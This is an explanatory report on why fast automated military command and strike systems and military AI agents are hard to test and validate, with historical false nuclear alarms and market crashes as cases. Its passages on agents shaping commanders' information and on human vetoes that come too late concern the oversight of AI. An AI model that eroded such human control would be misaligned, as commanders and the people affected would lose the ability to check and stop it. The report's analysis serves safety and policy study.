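# Why fast automated military command and strike systems are hard to validate

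## What are automated command and strike systems, and what does it take to validate one?

Automated command and strike systems combine sensors, software and weapons so that armed forces can detect threats, choose targets and direct fire faster than people could. The term covers two overlapping kinds of system. A command and control system consists of the people, procedures and software that turn information into military orders. A strike system is the chain of sensors, software, people and weapons that finds a target and attacks it. For example, a warship's interceptor battery is part of a strike system, while the network a fleet commander uses to assign ships to sectors is part of a command and control system. The same radar may feed both.

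Automated command and strike systems are not new. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s, according to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. But software now handles more of the steps between detecting a target and striking it. In June 2026 the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) launched "Agent Network", in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems around the clock and present commanders with options. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for the network, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026).

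Testing may not be able to show that these systems will work as promised. Buyers want them for their speed, which takes away the time a person would need to catch a mistake. The fastest are designed for a major war, which nobody can stage beforehand to test them.

### From radar echo to weapon release

When an anti-ship missile flies low towards a warship, the ship's radar picks up an echo. Software separates the echo from the clutter of the waves and joins successive echoes into a track with a speed and a heading. To assess the object, the software compares its track with airliner routes and known flight profiles, sends a coded radio challenge, and labels the object friendly, unknown or hostile. It then chooses which of several tracks to deal with first and works out which interceptor can reach it and by when that interceptor must launch. The launcher receives the order and fires the interceptor,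 whose own seeker steers it for the last stretch.

A person can intervene at any step in this chain. An officer can correct the label, pick another weapon, withhold the order or switch the battery off. Some weapons also let the officer call off the shot in flight, but only while the radio link holds. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final target groups on their screens but could not reverse that choice once a drone lost its signal. Just Security reports that each drone could still adjust its path, pick out targets and detonate without the signal.

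The human decision may be only a small part of the process. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, still classes a weapon as semi-autonomous when software acquires, tracks, identifies and ranks the targets, times the shot and guides the weapon to them, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The operator bases that decision on information the software has produced.

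AI agents give software a role earlier in the decision process. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent maintains a group of ships' shared picture of the situation and decides on its own which radars, aircraft, underwater sensors and allied networks to query. They count this as a share in the decision, because the choice of sources determines what information the commander can reason about, and that choice can pass to software without anyone deciding to hand it over.

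*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a similar observation to argue that the Pentagon should extend its definition of an autonomous weapon beyond the drone or missile to the software that assigns targets, and to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. Including targeting software is hard to dispute, since the existing test (can the system select and engage targets without further human intervention?) doesn't mention hardware. Including any agent whose actions can lead to destruction would cover a great many systems, such as one that reroutes ammunition trucks, and reviewers may not be able to examine so many well.

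### Who can stop it

The levels of human control differ most plainly in what happens when the person does nothing.

A decision-support system is software that recommends assessments, targets or plans, and nothing happens until a person turns a recommendation into an order. The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026, began as a tool of this kind for intelligence and targeting. Other systems also ready the weapon, but fire only if a person approves each attack. Writers call this having a human "in the loop", and Just Security matches it roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category.

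With a human "on the loop", the weapon fires unless the operator vetoes it. The Department of Defense calls these weapons operator-supervised, and requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Under full automation, the operator activates the system and has no further part. If a supervising operator needs fifteen seconds to understand what is happening and the engagement lasts ten, the operator can't make an informed veto in time, and the system is in practice fully automated.

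Under the American Directive 3000.09, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as they engage materiel, such as incoming missiles. The exemption is reasonable because a crew could be killed while waiting for approval. But it means that the weapons with the least time for a human check also skip the most senior review, though they must still pass the ordinary testing.

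The level of human control over a weapon can also change without any change to the weapon. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive explained in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target. The drones are technically capable of operating with less human control, and an order could quickly remove the approval step. Militaries have a practical reason to remove it, since by CSIS's count a strike with one first-person-view drone in Ukraine still takes three to six people. It is uncertain how far anyone has already gone toward removing the operator. Just Security relays reports that Russia's V2U drone can find, select and attack targets with no operator. CSIS says the V2U is closer to full autonomy than anything else fielded but is not fully autonomous, yet some pages later it describes Russia as "already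 fielding fully autonomous systems".

Official standards do not settle which level of human involvement is right. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US mission to the United Nations described this phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level varies with the setting. A Senate committee endorsed a draft law in June 2026 that would write the phrase into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Britain and a group of 42 states prefer "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Neither phrase specifies how many seconds a person should have to decide. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive; the definitions above come from the 2023 text.

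### How much time there is

The time budget of a decision runs from the first signal to the last moment at which the decision can still take effect. It is always shorter than the incoming weapon's flight time, because sensors take time to report and orders take time to work. The figures below are illustrations based on assumed round numbers, not measurements of any real system.

| Situation | Assumptions | Launch or first sight to impact | Time budget |
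|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile; decision whether to fire back before it lands | 10,000 km at an average 5.5 km/s; sensors report after 2 minutes; own missiles need 8 minutes from order to launch | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Submarine-launched missile; same decision | 2,000 km at an average 3.3 km/s; same delays | 10 minutes | none |
| Subsonic anti-ship missile | Radar sees it at 28 km; it flies at 300 m/s; the interceptor must leave 10 seconds before impact | 93 seconds | about 80 seconds |
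| Supersonic anti-ship missile | Same, at 900 m/s | 31 seconds | about 20 seconds |
| Planned air strike | Staff propose the target a day before the bomb falls; recall is possible until the last minute | 24 hours | almost 24 hours |

The 28-kilometre figure comes from the curvature of the Earth, which hides a missile flying 5 metres above the water from a radar 20 metres above it until the missile is that close. If a person needs a minute to check one track carefully, the crew facing the subsonic missile has time for only one check, and the crew facing the supersonic missile does not have time to finish one. This is the straightforward case for giving air-defence crews a veto instead of requiring their approval.

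The planned strike allows a day, but that may not be enough if the targets move or there are too many to review. In a Just Security scenario, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers a search for each of them. A headquarters can also put itself under time pressure, with no enemy missile in the air, by giving its reviewers many targets. If one team must review 1,000 proposed targets in 24 hours without a pause, it has 86 seconds for each, about as long as the ship's crew has against the subsonic missile.

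### Meeting the specification and being right for the job

Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation is checking that it does what is needed under the conditions in which it will really be used. A system can easily pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the specification for an air-defence battery requires it to treat as hostile any aircraft that fails to return the correct coded reply within two seconds. Testers fly or simulate 10,000 approaches, some with the right reply and some without, and the software labels every one as specified, so it passes verification. The battery is then used in a war in which one friendly aircraft in 200 returns with a broken transponder, the radio set that sends the reply. If 1,000 friendly flights pass the battery each day, it will label five of them hostile (again, the numbers are only an illustration).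 More tests against the same specification would not reveal the problem, because the fault lies in the specification.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires both verification and validation but defines neither in its glossary, and as a result the difference gets blurred. One clause calls for confidence that weapons will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", which is a demanding form of validation. Another has testers "verify and validate" that AI is robust "according to design requirements", but a check against design requirements is verification.

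An operational test comes closer to answering the real question, because the people who would ordinarily use the system try all of it under conditions as close to combat as possible. An operational test of the imaginary battery would expose the flaw only if somebody thought to include aircraft with battle damage.

Reasoning from the trial to the war requires an assurance case. Richard and colleagues divide this into claims about what must hold for the system to be acceptable, evidence from observing it, and an argument for why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in service. For the battery, the claim might be that it will not fire on friendly aircraft in the coming campaign, and the evidence would be the 10,000 correct labels. The argument must show that friendly aircraft in that campaign will answer the challenge as the test aircraft did, and it fails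 to. A file with plenty of evidence but no sound argument still looks like assurance, which is Richard and colleagues' main worry about AI agents. For instance, an agent that keeps a memory is no longer quite the system that testers examined the week before, even if nobody has updated it. Richard and colleagues infer the problem from how agents work and from 240 published testing practices. They ran no trials, so their work gives a reason to inspect the argument in each case but does not measure how often such arguments fail.

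The battery's makers could make their claim easier to support by limiting it to an operating envelope, a stated range of conditions that excludes airspace through which damaged friendly aircraft return. But an enemy might force the battery to operate outside that envelope.

### Lem's version of the argument

An early and very short version of the case against trusting such systems appears in a work of fiction, *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century* (Lem, 1983). Lem poses as a man who has secretly read a military history published in 2105 and hides its contents by presenting them as science fiction. Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish novelist who often reviewed imaginary books. He wrote the piece in Polish, but it was first published in German, as *Waffensysteme des 21. Jahrhunderts oder The Upside Down Evolution*, which is dated 1 October 1983. *The Upside-down Evolution German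 Suhrkamp 1983*, an entry in Lemopedia, a wiki on his work, lists that paperback, translated by Edda Werfel, as the first edition. The Polish collection that contains the piece and the English one, *One Human Minute*, both followed in 1986.

The argument in Lem's story that matters for command and strike systems is in a passage on the nuclear forces of the late twentieth century. It comes before the armies of synthetic insects that most readers remember, and does not depend on them. The argument contains three claims that Lem does not separate, though each can be true or false independently of the others.

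Lem argues that faster systems give chance a larger role. A commander with hours and miles to spare can correct an error with reserves or a retreat, but that is impossible when a fraction of a second decides the outcome. As Lem puts it, "Lightning-fast systems made lightning-fast mistakes." He also says that a system of a million parts, each of which fails one time in a million, is certain to break down. This is not quite right. If the parts fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent in a single use and passes 99 per cent only after five uses. He also appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which is unnecessary, since ordinary noise and delay in the electronics are enough to decide a contest that close.

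Engineers find the weak links in a large system through trial runs. Another claim is that, for a system built to fight a global nuclear war, no manoeuvre or computer simulation could "re-create the actual conditions". The difficulty is that those conditions include a thinking enemy and the destruction of much of what the system is meant to protect. Speed alone would not cause this difficulty. A car's airbag fires within a fraction of a second without anyone's approval, yet its makers can test it by crashing as many cars as they can afford.

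The last claim is that the arms race was heading for a "Pyrrhic situation". A Pyrrhic victory is one in which the winner loses more than it gains. Lem seems to mean both that each new weapon costs a fortune and is obsolete before it reaches the field, and that a beaten country could still destroy the victor with an automatic strike launched after its own destruction. Neither follows from speed or from the lack of a rehearsal. A fast, poorly tested system might win a war with few losses against an opponent who cannot retaliate, so the Pyrrhic claim also requires an opponent who can.

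## Why does speed give chance and error a larger role?

Lem asserted that faster systems leave more to chance, but he said little about how. Speed can have this effect in at least five ways. Crews who must hurry have less evidence, and less time to check an alarm that is probably false. A fast system does more harm before anyone can stop it. Random delays can decide a contest between two systems of nearly equal speed. Systems that respond to each other can start a chain of events that nobody chose. The numbers in the calculations below are illustrative assumptions unless the text names a source.

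### Less time means less evidence

Every sensor reading mixes signal with noise. Averaging many readings helps, because the signal stays the same while the noise partly cancels out. If the noise in each reading is independent of the rest, four times as many readings separate signal from noise twice as well. The separation therefore grows with the square root of the observation time:

d = k√t

Here t is the observation time and k depends on the sensor. The separation d is the gap between the average reading with a missile present and the average without one, measured in standard deviations of the noise (its typical spread). If the noise follows the normal bell curve and the crew sets its alarm threshold halfway between the two averages, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a real missile are both Φ(−d/2). Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x.

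If eight minutes of observation give a separation of 3, the rates of false alarms and missed missiles are each about 7 per cent. Cutting the time to two minutes halves the separation to 1.5 and raises each rate to about 23 per cent. The crew could keep false alarms at 7 per cent by requiring a stronger signal, but it would then miss half the real missiles.

Animals face a similar tradeoff. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews evidence that insects, rodents and primates make less accurate decisions when they hurry. An experiment in *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* helps to explain why. Two monkeys judged the motion of a pattern under conditions that favoured either speed or accuracy. When accuracy counted for more, they took longer and made fewer mistakes. The extra time would not have improved their answers if they had decided early and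 only delayed their responses, so they must have used it to gather evidence.

Waiting does not help when the same error affects every reading. If sunlight on a cloud looks like a missile launch in a satellite's data, several more minutes of that data may be just as convincing. The crew then needs time to check a different kind of sensor.

### Most alarms about a rare event are false

A warning system can be right on almost every day of its life and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. If the system never misses a real attack, the chance that an alarm is genuine is:

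p / (p + f(1 − p))

If the daily chance of an attack (p) is one in a million and the daily chance of a false alarm (f) is one in 10,000, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false, even though a false alarm occurs only about once in 27 years.

A few independent checks can make an alarm much more reliable. Suppose a second sensor, working on a different principle, wrongly confirms a false alarm one time in 100. Once it has confirmed the alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 50 per cent. If a third sensor of the same quality agrees, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. But each check takes time, and a crew that must act on the first alarm has to do so when the chance of a real attack is only 1 per cent.

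The right response to an alarm also depends on circumstances that sensors cannot measure. If the daily chance of attack in a severe crisis were one in 1,000 and the daily chance of a false alarm were one in 10,000, an alarm would be genuine about 91 per cent of the time. But a crisis also brings exercises, jamming and unusual flights. If these raised the daily chance of a false alarm to one in 100, only about 9 per cent of alarms would be genuine. Nobody has good measurements of either probability for a nuclear crisis, so an officer cannot calculate how far to trust an alarm.

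Air defence has a version of this problem with far more data, because friendly aircraft usually outnumber enemy missiles. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives figures for the American Patriot system in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for CNAS, a Washington think tank. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US-led coalition fielded 60 Patriot batteries and flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. They shot down two of these aircraft, which was a tiny share of the observations but 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements.

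### Mistakes multiply before anyone can stop them

If a fault makes a system take wrong actions at a rate r, and people need a time T to notice and halt it, the number of wrong actions is:

N = r × T

Suppose a headquarters needs 15 minutes to stop a system that is issuing wrong orders. A system that issues 10 wrong orders an hour will issue two or three in that time, and one that issues 1,000 an hour will issue 250.

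This comparison overstates the difference a little, because the fast system's mistakes become noticeable sooner. Suppose instead that staff notice the fault after five wrong orders and then need ten minutes to shut the system down. The slow system issues five wrong orders in half an hour, then one or two more during the shutdown. The fast system issues five in 18 seconds, then about 167 more during the shutdown. It still does about 25 times as much harm, because its speed shortens the time staff take to notice the fault but not the time they take to work out what to do about it.

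CNAS uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the system's task is, how fast it works and what kind of control the person has. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car. A brake pedal adds real safety when the car is moving slowly and the driver is attentive, but an inattentive driver who can grab the wheel at highway speed in dense traffic has only an illusion of control. Similarly, an operator's veto over an air-defence battery gives no real control if it comes too late.

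Hardware sometimes limits the damage an error can do. A launcher that holds 16 interceptors can fire at most 16 by mistake before someone reloads it. Software that assigns targets to a whole force has a much higher limit, or no practical limit.

### Narrow margins make the winner a matter of luck

When two sides race to act first, the faster one does not always win, because reaction times vary. Let m be its average lead and σ the standard deviation of each side's reaction time. If the variations are independent and follow the bell curve, the slower side wins with probability:

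Φ(−m / (σ√2))

The √2 appears because both sides' times vary. If σ and the average lead are both 1 millisecond, the slower side wins about 24 per cent of the time. If the average lead is 10 milliseconds instead, the slower side almost never wins.

By this formula, the role of chance depends on the size of the lead relative to ordinary variation, not on the shortness of the time itself, which Lem blamed. A race over microseconds is predictable if the machines vary only by nanoseconds. If crews vary by several minutes, even a race over minutes has a result close to random. Speed increases the role of luck only when leads shrink faster than variation does. This may well happen when rivals copy each other's improvements, because their average speeds converge while their equipment still suffers random delays.

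Financial markets are already so fast that random delays can affect who trades first. When news makes a quoted share price out of date, trading firms race to exploit the old price or to withdraw it. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports that research by Aquilina and colleagues on large British companies found about one such race a minute for each share. A typical race lasts 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and races account for about a fifth of trading volume. *Libra* (2019), a paper on fairer ways to match orders, says traders' speed advantages are now on the same scale as the random delays in their equipment. Differences in fetching data from memory can amount to several hundred nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and congested routers can add up to several hundred microseconds, many times the length of a race. Skill and money still matter. Six firms account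 for most of the wins and losses, so luck probably matters most among the few that are fast enough to compete.

A millisecond's lead matters in war only if the first action prevents the second. If two ships fire anti-ship missiles at each other a millisecond apart, both will have missiles in the air, and each must still defend itself. Narrow margins are more likely to decide fights where attacks take effect almost at once, such as jamming, some cyberattacks and duels between laser weapons. Lem's claim is therefore true of some fights but false of many others.

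### Small faults combine in fast, connected systems

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of how minor faults combine into disasters. He argued that systems are prone to such accidents when they have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others, with little slack for people to step in. AHRQ, a US healthcare research agency, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it starts. Perrow held that systems with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, which he called "normal" accidents.

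At Three Mile Island, a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed when it should have been open, and a pressure-release valve stuck open. A repair tag covered one indicator and another had failed. Within 13 seconds, according to CNAS, several automatic safety devices had operated and the staff had reacted. But the staff needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. In the meantime, they took some steps that were reasonable on the evidence they had but later proved wrong.

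Speed makes interactions worse when each response is larger than the one before. If every response is g times the size of the last and a round takes a time τ, then after a time T the disturbance has grown by a factor of:

g^(T/τ)

Suppose two rivals each answer the other's last action with 10 per cent more force. At one round a day, the original disturbance grows to 2.6 times its size in ten days, while at one round a second it grows to about 300 times its size in a minute. If each rival answers with 10 per cent less force, the disturbance dies away, and it does so sooner when the rounds are faster. Fast responses are therefore dangerous only when they amplify one another, and testers cannot tell whether this will happen by examining one side's system alone.

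Something similar happened on Wall Street on 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company's program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, without regard to price or time. So when others traded more, the program sold more.

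High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28 the standing orders to buy had fallen below 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover.

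Other markets took longer to settle. The Dow Jones index lost almost 10 per cent within minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back near normal by 3:08.

Analysts still dispute the cause of the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and independent research points to several causes acting together. The most useful finding for weapons testers comes from Kirilenko and colleagues, who compared the day of the crash with the three days before it. The most active high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way on all four days, so observing their software on the three ordinary days would not have revealed a fault. These traders also could not have absorbed the 75,000 contracts for sale, because the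 combined holdings of all the firms that routinely bought and resold contracts within the day never exceeded 6,000 over the four days.

Two years later, on 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in its software. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had stopped using a trading function in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped this function once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight reused the old function's activation signal for a new feature, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers.

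When trading began, that server treated 212 customer orders as if they could never be filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second, and lost about $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, the firm's system had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them. The SEC concluded that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

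Knight's loss resembles the accidents Perrow described, because unrelated changes made over nine years combined in a way that Knight's staff could not understand in time. But as the SEC pointed out, a second technician checking the installation could have prevented it.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's claim that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous but think he is too pessimistic. In their view, he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backup devices, which can themselves cause accidents. Engineers can also simplify a system or reduce its coupling. Air traffic controllers, for instance, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it does harm.

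Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looks for earlier causes of accidents in the way militaries buy software. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery's timing had become inaccurate because its computer had run for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew of the problem and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for that long. Ding argues that closer contact between programmers and soldiers would prevent many such accidents.

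These criticisms refute the claim that every such accident is inevitable. They are less reassuring about fast weapons, because a system with looser connections usually needs spare time between steps. An air traffic controller can make an airliner wait, but a ship's crew cannot delay an incoming missile. Simpler software and better displays can still help the crew, but the crew will have little spare time.

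### Could there be a flash war?

Scharre has used the Flash Crash to describe a possible "flash war", in which automated forces respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can control it. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he imagined swarms of thousands of drones on both sides, with commanders who, like coaches on the sidelines, could change the general instructions but not intervene. He expected this to be several decades away. No flash war has happened, so the argument depends on how closely war resembles a market.

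Financial markets have regulators who can halt trading. After 2010, American regulators introduced price bands that block trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The usual limits are 5, 10 or 20 per cent, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*. Automatic halts stopped trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Scharre noted in *Foreign Policy* (2018) that battlefields have no such protection. No referee can impose it on both armies, so the market analogy understates the danger in this respect.

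The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed that militaries build circuit breakers into their own AI systems. These could stop a malfunctioning system from firing at its own side, but they would work less well against mutual escalation, since a force that pauses alone may be destroyed. A mild version of this problem occurred in the Flash Crash. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, testified that its five-second pause stopped the fall in futures, while share prices, without a similar pause, kept falling. The company had an interest in praising its safeguard, but the official timeline also shows that extreme share trades continued after the pause.

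Weapons also take time to travel, whereas an electronic order crosses a market almost instantly. If each side waits for a missile to land before it answers, and the flight takes ten minutes, the two sides can complete only six rounds in an hour. If each round increases the violence by 10 per cent, six rounds multiply it by about 1.8, and leaders can intervene between rounds. This is a strong objection to the idea that a flash war could be fought with long-range missiles. The objection is weaker if each side responds to the other's launches, or to preparations for a launch, instead of waiting for the impact.

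In cyberattacks, jamming and close-range drone fights, flight time gives little protection, and the pace depends on how fast each side makes decisions. A flash war is most plausible in these kinds of fighting, and it could then spread to slower weapons. For example, a rapid cyber exchange might accidentally disable a warning satellite, and the satellite's owner might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

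### When automation gives people more time

Automation can also work in the opposite direction. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that it could speed up the processing of a nuclear warning, make the information more reliable and so "buy more time for decision makers". The time left for thought is the time budget minus the time that analysis takes:

thinking time = time budget − analysis time

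The intercontinental missile in the earlier table leaves a time budget of 20 minutes. If staff need 12 minutes to combine the sensor reports, a leader has eight minutes to decide. If software combines them in two minutes, the leader has 18. Better software could also compare several independent sensors before raising an alarm. If this cut the daily chance of a false alarm from one in 10,000 to one in a million, about half of alarms would be genuine instead of 1 per cent, assuming the same chance of attack.

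This argument is sound when something outside the decision process, such as a missile's flight time, fixes the deadline. The software must also be about as accurate as the staff it replaces, and its sensors must not share a weakness. A country whose forces can survive a first strike gains the most, because it can use the extra minutes and even let the deadline pass.

Faster analysis gives commanders less extra time to think when an opponent controls the deadline. If both sides in a drone battle halve the time they need to analyse what they see, each may attack sooner, and neither commander gains any time to think. Commanders can also use the saved time to make more strikes. A headquarters whose software analyses targets ten times as fast could spend ten times as long checking each one, or it could strike ten times as many.

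## What happened when warning and air-defence crews had only minutes?

Crews who watch for missiles and hostile aircraft have received mistaken warnings many times, and official inquiries and declassified records document some of these events almost minute by minute. In the nuclear cases, people recognised the mistake before anyone fired, but in several air-defence cases they did not, and their missiles hit friendly aircraft or airliners.

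### The exercise that looked like an attack

According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching on 9 November 1979. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon's command centre and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles.

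Robert Gates, then a White House official and later head of the CIA, put the president's time to decide at three to seven minutes of the missiles' half-hour flight.

American forces used the first minutes to get ready. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Meanwhile, the warning centre checked its sensors. Radar sites reported no attack, and after six minutes satellite data had not confirmed one either.

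Early press reports blamed the false alarm on a technician who loaded the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats this version in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. But the documents show that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated". Engineers could still block the route without knowing the exact cause. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says NORAD built a separate site for testing software away from the operational system.

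In 1996, Gates published a more dramatic version of the alarm, which he had heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. In this version, Brzezinski learned by telephone of 250 incoming missiles and then of 2,200, and was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. These numbers do not match the 1,400 on the screens, so Gates or Brzezinski may have merged two alarms.

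### How often the alarm was raised

After more false alarms in June 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gave the official counts. Whenever a sensor picked up something suspicious, duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president.

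| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

On average, officers had to consider a possible threat to North America about every five days in 1979 and every two to three days in early 1980. None was an attack, as expected from the earlier calculation about rare events.

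The counts include events that were not false alarms in the strict sense. Many routine conferences followed a planned change to a sensor, and one of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real missiles. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one of them appeared to threaten an unusual area.

Another of the four began on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, received a call about it at four in the morning. He found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

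The remaining two, half of the military's most serious alerts, came from computers. The November exercise caused one, and a faulty chip caused the other the following June. The official counts include thousands of harmless sensor readings but leave out most computer errors, because NORAD kept no record of those errors before June 1980. Its spokesmen thought they happened two or three times a year.

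### A chip that turned zeros into twos

The chip first malfunctioned on 28 May 1980. A display at SAC showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and one at the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980). The numbers disappeared before anyone acted, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

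Early on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's rules called for this step even when the data were doubtful. The display cleared, but six minutes after the first warning it showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. After another six minutes, a display at the Pentagon showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 that had supposedly already landed.

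The officers had plenty of evidence that the warning was false. The satellites and some of the radars sent data directly to the command posts, where it appeared on the same boards as the computer's results and showed no launches. The posts received different numbers from one another, and the numbers matched no pattern that a real attack would produce. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes, but the alert still lasted 33 minutes.

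Procedure was one reason for the delay. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically triggered other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Investigators traced the fault to a communications device at NORAD that constantly sent test messages to the other command posts. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the device replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so its staff could not see what the other posts were seeing.

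NORAD installed software to catch the error if it happened again, and ran the system in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. On 6 June the error returned, and the new software did not stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate post's showed 2,020. SAC started its bombers' engines again, then ended the alert after 17 minutes.

NORAD made more thorough repairs after the second alarm. It changed the format of its test messages, added a display of what it was sending, and began checking that outgoing messages matched the original data. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the bombers. The diagnosis of a faulty 46-cent chip was less certain than its fame suggests. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests, although a contractor's later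 analysis still named it as the cause. The stray twos attributed to the chip would explain a display of 200 or 2,020 missiles, but not one of 9,000 or six.

### Five missiles over the Soviet Union

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's command centre south of Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Ground radars could not check the report at first, because missiles from America would take several more minutes to rise above their horizon. Operators could not see any missiles in the satellite's pictures.

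Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm, and the radars later detected nothing. He said in interviews that he distrusted the new system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glow of rocket engines.

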